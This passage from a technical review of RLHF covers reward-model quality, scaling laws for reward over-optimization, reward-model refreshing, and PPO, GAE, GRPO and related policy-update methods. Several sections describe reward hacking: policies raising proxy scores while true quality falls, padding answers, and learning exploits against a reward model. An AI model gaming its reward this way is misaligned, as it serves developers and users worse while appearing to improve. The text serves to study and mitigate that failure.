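All the scores were on a common scale, since otherwise multiplying a model's scores by ten would multiply its variance by a hundred. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation may not hold generally, because these results come from a handful of reward models, one of them built to be accurate and slow. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward faster than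 training on the true reward itself. Accuracy matters more in longer runs, where true reward under an imperfect model levels off sooner and may fall. The average of variance and accuracy predicted gains in true reward better (0.94) than either measure alone.

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Razin and colleagues paired four public reward models with several policies and found that the best reward model depended on the policy. The least accurate reward model had the highest variance with every policy. Training with it raised its own score the most, but did not produce the largest gain in true reward.

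### Whether benchmark rank predicts the trained policy

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, most with one correct response and three wrong ones. Malik and colleagues scored 113 reward models on it and used each to choose among 16 responses on tasks in math, code, knowledge and instruction following. The correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 performance was 0.87.

The results were different with PPO. The team used 17 of the reward models to train Tülu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine evaluation tasks before training. Weak reward models produced weaker policies. But among reward models that shared the policy's lineage and were trained on the same prompts used for PPO, those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, near the 60.3 of a comparable DPO model. When either the lineage or the prompts differed, results dropped sharply, and some of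 the highest-ranked reward models barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that a team should apply the training recipe of a top reward model to its own policy's lineage rather than download the model. However, they report the best checkpoint of each run, so reward models that looked equivalent could still differ in how long a policy can be optimized against them before it gets worse.

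In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. They used each model to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with reinforcement learning. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on outside evaluations while the other kept improving. Lai and colleagues attribute the collapse to correct verdicts reached for bad reasons, such as choosing the more sympathetic reply because it had bullet points. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

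Across their reward models, plain accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the trained policy's average score. Counting a verdict as correct only if its reasons were also sound raised the correlation to between 0.92 and 0.96. However, the comparison covers few reward models and uses the team's own metric, for which another language model (Gemini 3 Pro) wrote the reference reasons and judged the match. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests judgements tailored to individual users, also claims a closer correlation with best-of-n and PPO results than earlier benchmarks. Benchmark accuracy is useful for rejecting poor reward models, but a short training run with the actual policy is better for choosing among the rest.

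### How over-optimization grows

Measuring over-optimization with human raters is expensive because each measurement needs many new comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and recorded the gold score during optimization.

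Let $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$, the square root of the policy's divergence from where it started. With the initial gold score set to zero, the curves were

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

for best-of-n sampling and PPO respectively, with separately fitted constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Both curves rise, peak and fall, although the proxy score keeps climbing. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. The PPO curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$. The PPO formula cannot be right near the start, where its slope is infinite.

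One prompt in the study was a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 with a 12-million-parameter proxy chose "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose a sentence about a tornado picking up debris, which raised the proxy score to 0.90 and lowered the gold score to −0.34. Results for single prompts are noisy, and the smooth curves appear only in averages across prompts.

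Larger proxies led to higher peak gold scores. For PPO, $\alpha$ stayed the same at every size while $\beta$ fell smoothly as size increased, so the policy could move further before the gold score declined. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size had a loss near 0.693, the loss from random guessing. Training for four epochs on 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.684 and did not improve the gold score, while one epoch on 8,000 gave a loss of 0.655 and improved it. A second epoch is therefore no substitute for new comparisons, even though it helped Malik and colleagues' models.

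A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started with a higher score, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL. PPO used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so a KL limit taken from best-of-n experiments does not carry over to PPO. These runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, it had the same effect as early stopping and did not improve the gold score reached at a given KL, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

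They offer an explanation for each constant. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, half of every point gained is noise. This lowers $\alpha$ but never makes true quality fall, so the decline must have another cause, which they expect to be mostly extrapolation. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy will keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. The main limit of the study is that the gold model stands in for people, so the study doesn't measure errors that labelers themselves make, such as choosing an answer that only looks right.

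The same curve appears without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the PPO formula to DPO-style methods, using GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic fit.

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which responses have independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation $s$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the average gain in true reward is at most

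$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $m$ normal draws lies only about $s\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average. Tenfold more comparisons therefore justify a KL budget only about 2.3 larger, and if the gain follows the bound, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by roughly a quarter.

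To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The peak gold score closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, although $\log M$ fit equally well for the smallest proxy. The pattern also held when label noise reversed a third of the preferences. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of reference samples that approximates the KL-regularized optimum, but did not train a policy. The law therefore roughly indicates how returns from labels diminish, but does not set a KL limit for PPO.

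### Ensembles, weight averaging and pessimism

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained on the same task, usually from different random seeds. Averaging their scores reduces errors that the members do not share. Pessimistic scoring lowers the score wherever the members disagree, for instance by taking the minimum. Suppose three reward models give an ordinary good answer 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and a strange one 0.4, 0.5 and 3.0. The strange answer has the higher average (1.3 to 1.0), but the ordinary one has the higher minimum (0.9 to 0.4). Weight averaging instead merges the members' parameters into one model. This takes no more compute to run than a single reward model, but it produces only one score, so disagreement between the members can't be measured.

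Aouad and colleagues describe a 2023 proof by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided that the comparisons cover the relevant responses. Aouad and colleagues also cite experimental work, including *Reward model ensembles help mitigate overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) and a paper by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) whose title states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Taking the minimum score across an ensemble will not help if every member has the same error, such as overrating long answers because they all learned from the same labelers. Gao and colleagues note that reward models tend to be substantially correlated.

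Lai and colleagues tried to remove the shortcuts directly. They rewarded a generative reward model only when both its verdict and its reasons matched a reference, and compared it with one trained on verdicts alone. With 14-billion-parameter reward models, the policy's average over eight benchmarks rose from 53.9 before reinforcement learning to 61.7 with the new method and 59.4 with verdicts alone. With 8-billion-parameter reward models, the averages were 59.7 and 57.6. Using Qwen3-8B as the judge without reward-model training gave 58.1, slightly better than training it on verdicts alone. In the 8-billion-parameter run with the new method, however, the policy's score on an instruction-following benchmark fell from 32.0 to 26.9.

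### Retraining as the policy moves

All of these defences work with a fixed set of comparisons, and reinforcement learning moves the policy away from the responses in that set. Razin and colleagues' measurements give an idea of the cost. The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback pairs was right 76% of the time on similar pairs but only 59% of the time on the policy's own responses, where it also had half the reward variance of the model trained on on-policy pairs. Refreshing the reward model means collecting new comparisons where the policy is now:

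1. Sample pairs of responses from the current policy on the training prompts.
2. Ask people to compare them, and set some of the pairs aside for testing.
3. Retrain the reward model on the old and new comparisons together.
4. Run reinforcement learning against the new reward model, either restarting from the SFT model or continuing from the current policy.

Keeping old comparisons sacrifices little accuracy on the policy's own responses. In Razin and colleagues' table, the reward model trained on a mixture with 75% on-policy pairs nearly matched the fully on-policy one on those responses and was ten points more accurate on the others. Old comparisons also help if the policy has come to pad every answer, because both responses in each new on-policy pair will then have padding and the labels will contain no evidence against it. Comparing current responses with ones from earlier checkpoints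 avoids this problem. Restarting from the SFT model discards the exploits that the policy has learned but requires repeating the run. Continuing from the current policy takes less compute, but the new reward model must then be good enough to train those exploits away.

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic updated the reward model and the policy about once a week with fresh human feedback. Meta's Llama 2 team did something similar in 2023, gathering new comparisons of its latest chat model's responses before the next round of tuning.

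Gao and colleagues used their PPO formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose a run covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If each stage gains $\frac{d}{k}\big(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\big)$, the total is

$$R=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k).$$

Refreshing adds $\beta d\log k$ to the gold score. The benefit grows with the distance covered, $d$, and at a given distance each doubling of the number of stages, $k$, adds the same amount. Refreshing reduces the losses from extrapolation but doesn't change $\alpha$ or the losses from ordinary noise that it reflects. The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same at every stage and that distances add up. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption, and both must eventually fail. The formula implies that a run with $k$ stages goes $k$ times as far before its peak and gains $k$ times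 as much, without limit.

### Deciding when to refresh

The reward curve cannot answer this question because it rose in both of Lai and colleagues' runs. The most direct test is to label a few hundred new pairs from the current policy and compare the reward model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on pairs from the initial policy. With 400 pairs in each set and accuracy around 66%, the standard error of the difference is about 3.4 percentage points, so a drop of less than about seven points could be noise. Accuracy may also drop because a more consistent policy produces responses that are harder for anyone to rank. Having two people label part of each set shows whether they also agree less often on the newer pairs.

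The same labels can be used to check the reward model's calibration. Among pairs with a score gap near 1, people should choose the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time. If they now do so only 60% of the time, the policy is producing responses for which the scores exaggerate differences in quality. A blind comparison of the latest checkpoint with an earlier one tests whether training has passed the peak in Gao and colleagues' curves. If the average score has clearly risen but people do not prefer the later checkpoint, further training against this reward model is likely to make the policy worse.

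Developers can track two other signals throughout training without collecting labels. Growing disagreement within an ensemble of reward models suggests that the policy is producing responses unlike those the models were trained on, though it misses errors that all members share. Falling reward variance suggests that the reward model no longer distinguishes between the policy's responses. Variance also falls when the policy settles on good answers, so a drop is a reason to collect labels but doesn't by itself justify retraining.

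## Updating the policy with PPO and a critic

The reward model scores only finished responses, but PPO treats each token as a separate decision. The critic estimates how much each decision helped, and clipping limits how much one batch of responses can change the policy.

### Generation as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning describes sequential problems in terms of states, actions and rewards. For a language model, the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus every token before position $t$, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. The next state is $s_t$ with $a_t$ appended, so the only randomness comes from the policy's sampling. The sequence ends at position $T$, normally with an end-of-sequence token.

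The KL charge falls on every token, and the reward model's score arrives with the last one:

$$r_t=-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}+\begin{cases}r(x,y) & t=T\\ 0 & t<T.\end{cases}$$

Suppose a three-token response scores 2.0, its log ratios are 0.4, −0.2 and 1.0, and $\beta=0.05$. The per-token rewards are then −0.02, 0.01 and 1.95. They add up to 1.94, the same penalized reward $R(x,y)$ that the whole response would get. But the return from a given token,

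$$G_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{k-t}r_k,$$

leaves out the charges on earlier tokens, which that token could not have affected. The discount factor $\gamma$ would make later rewards count for less if it were below 1. RLHF code almost always sets it to 1 because, as Lambert explains, the score judges the response as a whole and gives no reason to value one position above another.

### From values to advantages

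The critic's output $V(s_t)$, called the value, predicts the return from state $s_t$ onward. Comparing the predictions before and after a token gives the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

where the value after the last token is zero. If the critic were perfect, $\delta_t$ would be exactly the token's advantage, the change in expected return from choosing that token. With a real critic, errors in $V(s_{t+1})$ bias the estimate. The alternative, $G_t-V(s_t)$, uses the critic only as a baseline and so has no such bias, but it is noisy because it includes the luck of every later token.

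Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, interpolates between the two. It averages estimates that look $n$ tokens ahead before relying on the critic, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ for each extra token. The average simplifies to

$$A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda A_{t+1}.$$

Code computes it backward from the last token. For the response above, with $\gamma=1$ and values of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.2:

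| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value $V(s_t)$ | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Reward $r_t$ | −0.02 | 0.01 | 1.95 |
| Error $\delta_t$ (the advantage at $\lambda=0$) | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Advantage at $\lambda=0.95$ | 1.35 | 1.12 | 0.75 |
| Advantage at $\lambda=1$ | 1.44 | 1.16 | 0.75 |

The last error is $1.95-1.2=0.75$. The second advantage is $0.41+0.95\times0.75\approx1.12$, and the first is $0.28+0.95\times1.12\approx1.35$. The first token has the largest advantage even though its reward is negative, because the critic predicted a return of only 0.5 at that point and the actual return was 1.94.

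### The clipped loss

PPO computes the importance ratio separately for each token:

$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the batch. It changes with every batch, unlike the frozen reference policy in the KL penalty. PPO maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_tA_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big],$$

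and the loss is the negative of this. The clip function moves any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ to the nearer end of the range. A common value for $\varepsilon$ is 0.2.

If earlier gradient steps have made a token 30% more likely, its ratio is 1.3. With an advantage of 1, its unclipped term is 1.3 and its clipped term is 1.2, so the minimum is 1.2. That is a constant, so its gradient is zero and the token no longer affects the update.

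| Ratio | Objective, advantage +1 | Gradient? | Objective, advantage −1 | Gradient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | Yes | −0.8 | No |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | Yes | −1.0 | Yes |
| 1.3 | 1.2 | No | −1.3 | Yes |

The gradient is zero only when the probability has moved far enough in the intended direction. If a bad token has become more likely, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so PPO can still correct the mistake.

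Once a ratio reaches the limit, clipping removes the incentive to move it further, but the ratio can still go past the limit because one large gradient step can overshoot and updates for other tokens change the same parameters. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reproduction of OpenAI's 2019 code, used a clip range of 0.2. After two epochs, the largest ratio was 1.23 with one version of the Adam optimizer and 1.81 with another. Every ratio is 1 on the first gradient step after sampling, so clipping has no effect if a team takes only one step per batch. Tülu 3 used four PPO update iterations per batch for its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, but Lambert reports that its developers cut this to one for the 405-billion-parameter model to keep training stable.

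### Other trust regions

A trust region is the set of policies close enough to $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the batch to remain reliable for estimating updates. PPO's predecessor, trust region policy optimization, limited the divergence between the old and new distributions over all actions. PPO checks only the probability ratio of the sampled token, which takes much less computation.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this shortcut suits small action spaces but not the large vocabulary of a language model. They measure change by total variation, half the sum of the absolute changes in probability:

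$$D_{\text{TV}}=\frac12\sum_a\big|\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)-\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s_t)\big|=\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[|\rho_t-1|\big].$$

PPO's test is therefore a poor, single-sample estimate of this quantity. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although only about 0.01 of the probability mass has moved. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, its ratio is 0.808 and PPO allows the change, although 0.19 of the mass has moved.

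Their replacement, Divergence PPO (DPPO), drops a token's gradient only if the update is moving away from $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and the estimated divergence at that position exceeds a threshold $\delta$. Storing full distributions would take too much memory, so the simplest version estimates the divergence as $|\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)-\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)|$, the change in the sampled token's probability. A version that also tracked the 20 most likely tokens performed about the same.

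Lambert lists 0.2 as DPPO's default threshold, which would still allow the fall from 0.99 to 0.80. At this threshold, DPPO would never be stricter than ordinary PPO about lowering a probability, since PPO with $\varepsilon=0.2$ already stops at a 20% drop, which is at most 0.2 in absolute terms. The practical difference is that the probabilities of rare tokens can change more freely. The theory behind the method does not determine the threshold. Qi and colleagues bound the error of the PPO-style objective by $2\xi T(T-1)D^2$, where $\xi$ is the largest possible absolute reward and $D$ is the largest total variation at any position. For a response of 1,000 tokens, a $D$ of 0.001 makes the bound about $2\xi$, as large as the whole range of possible rewards.

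The experiments are more persuasive. On math problems with verifiable rewards, Qi and colleagues removed PPO's clip only for tokens with a probability below 0.1, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned substantially faster. Removing only the lower limit gave a fast start followed by a decline, and removing only the upper limit helped little, so the improvement required removing both. In larger runs, with models of up to 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster and more stably than clipped baselines.

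They also traced training collapses in a 1.5-billion-parameter model to at most 0.5% of updates, which had a negative advantage and lowered a token's probability by more than 0.5. Blocking only those updates stabilized the run. But these updates have probability ratios below 0.5, so a PPO clip on the same ratio would block them too. This result is therefore stronger evidence for having a trust region than for using DPPO's particular one.

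In one test with a learned reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, DPPO raised the score faster and further than GRPO for two policies, Gemma-2-9B-It and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The tuned Qwen3 model also reached an 81% length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark judged by a language model, which is some evidence that the higher score was not only over-optimization. All of these experiments computed advantages from group averages, so they do not show how DPPO works with a critic.

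Three earlier alternatives keep the ratio but use it differently. DAPO, a GRPO variant, raises only the upper clipping limit, typically to 1.28, so that the probability of unlikely tokens can increase more. Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) computes one ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of the token ratios, on the argument that the correction should be made at the same level as the reward. CISPO clips the ratio but uses it only as a fixed weight on the gradient, so every token still contributes, including rare but important ones. However, this leaves no trust region, and training with CISPO collapsed in Qi and colleagues' stability test.

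### Training the critic

The critic learns by regression. Its parameters $\phi$ minimize

$$\tfrac12\big(V_\phi(s_t)-V_t^{\text{target}}\big)^2,\qquad V_t^{\text{target}}=A_t+V_{\text{old}}(s_t),$$

where $V_{\text{old}}$ is the critic's prediction when the policy sampled the batch. In the three-token example, the targets are 1.85, 1.92 and 1.95. With $\lambda=1$ the target is just the observed return $G_t$.

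Some implementations, including OpenAI's 2019 code, also clip the critic's prediction. They compute the loss a second time with $V_\phi$ held within $\varepsilon_v$ of $V_{\text{old}}$ and keep the larger of the two losses. If the old prediction is 0.5, the target is 1.85 and $\varepsilon_v=0.2$, the gradient is zero once the prediction rises above 0.7. This prevents sudden jumps in the critic, but a critic that starts far from the truth takes longer to correct.

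The critic's initialization matters a great deal. Hugging Face documents that OpenAI's 2019 code attached a value output to the policy network and set its weights to zero, so the critic initially predicted zero everywhere. Stiennon and colleagues instead initialized the critic as a copy of the reward model, which became common practice. Both networks map text to a number, but the reward model is trained only on its output at the end of a complete response, whereas the critic must predict the eventual reward from every unfinished prefix.

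Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found that this mismatch can ruin a training run. (CoT, or chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) A reward model tends to give lower scores to less complete text, so the initial values rise along the response, and GAE counts each rise toward a positive advantage. Suppose the values climb by 0.02 per token up to the final reward. In a 100-token response with $\lambda=0.95$, the first token gets an advantage of about 0.40, the tenth from last 0.16 and the last 0.02, regardless of the response's content. In their runs, early tokens had the most inflated advantages, and the policy's responses quickly became shorter, which destroyed the long reasoning that the tasks needed.

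Another problem persists throughout training because the final reward reaches token $t$ directly with weight only $\lambda^{T-t}$, and the rest must come through the critic's predictions. In OpenAI's style tasks from 2019, which had 24-token responses, $\lambda=0.95$ would give the first token 31% of the final reward directly. A token 100 tokens from the end would get 0.6%. An accurate critic could make up for this, but the critic's own targets have the same decay, so it learns its early values almost entirely from its later ones, which may also be wrong.

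### Repairing the critic

Yuan and colleagues' value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO) includes a remedy for each problem. Before reinforcement learning begins, value pretraining freezes the policy, samples responses from it and trains the critic on the observed returns. During reinforcement learning, decoupled GAE uses $\lambda=1$ for the critic's targets, so the final reward reaches every position without decay. It keeps $\lambda=0.95$ for the policy's advantages, where noise is more harmful.

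Yuan and colleagues tested VC-PPO on Qwen2.5-32B with a verifiable reward (+1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one) and no KL penalty. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with a context limit of 8,000 tokens, ordinary PPO solved 5.6% of problems per attempt, GRPO 35.8% and VC-PPO 41.9%. At 16,000 tokens, GRPO reached 38.9% and VC-PPO 48.8%. The gain stated in their introduction, from 5.6 to 49.0, compares runs with different context limits. VC-PPO's advantage over GRPO did not extend to a science benchmark and a programming benchmark, where the two scored within a point of each other.

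During pretraining, the critic's loss fell quickly and then slowly. Yuan and colleagues think the critic first learns the general range of returns and only later learns which tokens make success more likely, so a brief warm-up would end before the useful learning begins. Stopping pretraining after 50, 100 or 150 steps gave AIME scores of 20.6, 30.1 and 25.1 after the same amount of policy training. They attribute the decline at 150 steps to overfitting, though single runs on such a small benchmark can easily differ by a few points.

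They also varied the policy's $\lambda$ while keeping the critic's at 1:

| Policy's $\lambda$ | AIME score |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 34.3 |
| 0.95 | 41.3 |
| 0.99 | 41.9 |
| 1.00 | 29.4 |

At $\lambda=1$ the critic is only a baseline, and the result was worse than the 35.8 that GRPO reached without a critic. The critic helped only when the advantages also used its predictions for later tokens. This is the best evidence in the study that token-level values carry useful information. But using those predictions also means that critic errors can bias the policy. Yuan and colleagues claim to prove that any value function can be used here without adding bias, but their argument shows this only for the baseline $V(s_t)$. The predictions for later states depend on the chosen token, so they stay in the estimate.

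A follow-up from the same ByteDance group, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept both repairs and made the policy's $\lambda$ depend on the response length $l$:

$$\lambda_{\text{policy}}=1-\frac{1}{\alpha l},\qquad\alpha=0.05.$$

GAE's horizon is then roughly 5% of the response length, which gives $\lambda=0.95$ at 400 tokens and 0.998 at 10,000. At any realistic length, the final reward's direct weight in the first token's advantage is still only about $e^{-20}$, so advantage estimates for early tokens depend almost entirely on the critic. For ordinary chat, $\lambda$ also needs a lower limit, because the formula makes it negative for responses under 20 tokens.

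VAPO made seven changes to PPO in total. The team removed each in turn, again with Qwen2.5-32B and verifiable rewards, and measured the average score on AIME 2024:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| DAPO, which has no critic | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |
| VAPO without value pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without decoupled GAE | 33 |
| VAPO without length-dependent $\lambda$ | 45 |
| VAPO without the higher upper clip limit | 46 |
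| VAPO without equal weight for every token in the loss | 53 |
| VAPO without an added imitation loss on correct answers | 54 |
| VAPO with one response per prompt instead of 16 | 55 |

Three repeats of the full method all peaked at 60 or 61. The ablations leave little doubt that a badly trained critic ruined PPO on this task. They are weaker evidence that a critic beats a group average, because the imitation loss, for example, could also be added to DAPO, and no run removed only the critic from VAPO. *VAPO* notes that another project, Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained a critic, computed advantages from full returns and did only about as well as methods without a critic. That fits the poor result at $\lambda=1$ in the VC-PPO experiments.

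### When a critic is worth having

A critic lets PPO assign different advantages to different tokens in a response, although the reward model scores only the whole response. The critic learns from many responses which prefixes tend to lead to high rewards, so a wrong step can receive a negative advantage even if the response eventually succeeds. Methods without a critic usually give every token in a response the same advantage.

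A critic also needs only one response per prompt, whereas a group average needs several. In the VAPO comparison, both sampling schemes generated 8,192 responses per batch, either one for each of 8,192 prompts or 16 for each of 512. The single-response version still scored 55, so a critic makes it practical to use a wider range of prompts in each batch. If a pass-or-fail checker fails every response to a prompt, a group average gives them all zero advantage, while a critic can still separate better steps from worse ones. Learned rewards rarely tie, so this benefit mostly disappears in RLHF.

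But a critic is usually a second trained network as large as the policy, and its mistakes bias the gradient whenever $\lambda$ is below 1. These mistakes also change over time, because each policy update changes the returns the critic has to predict. Both ByteDance teams set the critic's learning rate to twice the policy's to help it keep up. Lambert observes that research has not established best practices for training a value function from a language model, and in 2026 Qi and colleagues described critic training as expensive and often noisy.

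None of the VC-PPO or VAPO results used a learned reward. Chat responses are often much shorter than long reasoning traces, so the final reward decays less severely. InstructGPT shows that PPO with a critic can work in that setting without these repairs. The initialization problem should still occur there, however, because it comes from the reward model. Value pretraining is a reasonable precaution, since it took 50 to 100 steps in these experiments and needs no new human labels. A team can then plot the average advantage against token position before the first policy update. If early tokens have consistently higher advantages, the critic still needs training.

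## Updating the policy without a critic

A critic takes a lot of memory, and a badly initialized one can ruin a training run. Several algorithms drop the critic and compute the baseline directly from reward scores. *ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much memory this could save on a 7-billion-parameter model. The critic and everything needed to train it took 46% of GPU memory, while the reward model took 4%.

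### A whole response as one action

In most reinforcement learning problems, an agent cannot predict exactly how its environment will respond to an action, and it receives rewards along the way. Li and colleagues point out that text generation has neither feature, since the model appends each token it chooses and only the finished response gets a score. Choosing tokens one after another is therefore equivalent to choosing one response from all possible responses. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Back to Basics* that RLHF is a contextual bandit problem whose single action is the whole response.

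The policy still generates text token by token, but the update uses a single advantage for the whole response:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(R(x,y)-b\big)\sum_{t}\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

$R$ includes the KL penalties on all tokens, whereas PPO leaves the penalties on earlier tokens out of a later token's return. The extra terms average to zero in the gradient but add noise to it.

*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) groups PPO with the methods in this section because they all assume a reward of zero for intermediate tokens. PPO therefore starts with no better information about individual tokens than the other methods do.

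The traditional objection to dropping the critic is that the gradient becomes too noisy. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that this matters less when training starts from a capable language model, because only a few tokens are likely at each step. In their Llama SFT model, after the first token of a response, the most probable token had about 60% of the probability and the top 16 had more than 90%.

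### Choosing a baseline

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the simplest policy-gradient algorithm. One version uses the average of all rewards so far in training as its baseline:

$$b_{\text{MA}}=\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}R(x^s,y^s).$$

This moving average takes almost no computation, but it is the same for every prompt. That is a particular weakness with a learned reward, because the Bradley–Terry loss compares only responses to the same prompt. Adding a different constant to each prompt's scores leaves the loss unchanged, so a reward model might score every answer to one prompt near 5 and every answer to another near −1 even if the answers are equally good. With a baseline of 2, all the answers to the first prompt get positive advantages and all the answers to the second get negative ones. The effects of these offsets cancel over many samples, but they make each update noisier.

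ReMax uses a baseline specific to the prompt. It generates one extra response $\hat y$ greedily, always taking the most probable next token, and subtracts its score:

$$A(x,y)=r(x,y)-r(x,\hat y).$$

*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains that the name ReMax combines REINFORCE with argmax. ReMax uses the reward of the greedy response as a baseline, and because that response doesn't depend on the sampled one, the gradient stays unbiased. On Llama-2-7B, ReMax ran about 1.6 times as fast as PPO, even though it also has to generate the greedy response. A Mistral-7B model tuned with ReMax won 94.78% of comparisons with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. Li and colleagues report that ReMax matched or beat PPO, and suggest that easier tuning may be the reason. ReMax removes four of PPO's hyperparameters, including the clip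 range and the critic's learning rate.

The greedy response serves only as a baseline, so the policy learns nothing else from it. RLOO makes fuller use of its samples. It draws $k$ responses to a prompt and gives each one the mean reward of the others as its baseline:

$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j=\frac{k}{k-1}\big(R_i-\bar R\big),$$

where $\bar R$ is the mean of all $k$ rewards. With two responses, the gradient estimate becomes

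$$\tfrac12(R_1-R_2)\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_1\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_2\mid x)\big),$$

which raises the better response and lowers the worse one in proportion to the gap between them. A baseline from so few samples is itself noisy. If rewards for a prompt have variance $\sigma^2$, RLOO's advantages have variance $\sigma^2k/(k-1)$. This is twice the variance with a perfect baseline at $k=2$, a third more at $k=4$ and 7% more at $k=16$.

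### Dividing by the spread

GRPO also compares responses to the same prompt, but it divides by their standard deviation. For a group of $G$ responses,

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token in the response gets this advantage, and the update then uses PPO's clipped ratios. GRPO normally applies the KL penalty as a separate term in the loss.

The table gives the advantages for two prompts with four responses each, leaving out KL charges.

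| Rewards | RLOO advantages | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 6 | −2.67, −1.33, 0, 4.00 | −1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60 |
| 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.1 | −0.13, 0, 0, 0.13 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |

Both groups have a mean of 3, but their standard deviations are 1.87 and 0.07. GRPO therefore weights a given difference in reward about 26 times as heavily in the second group as in the first, while RLOO weights it equally in both.

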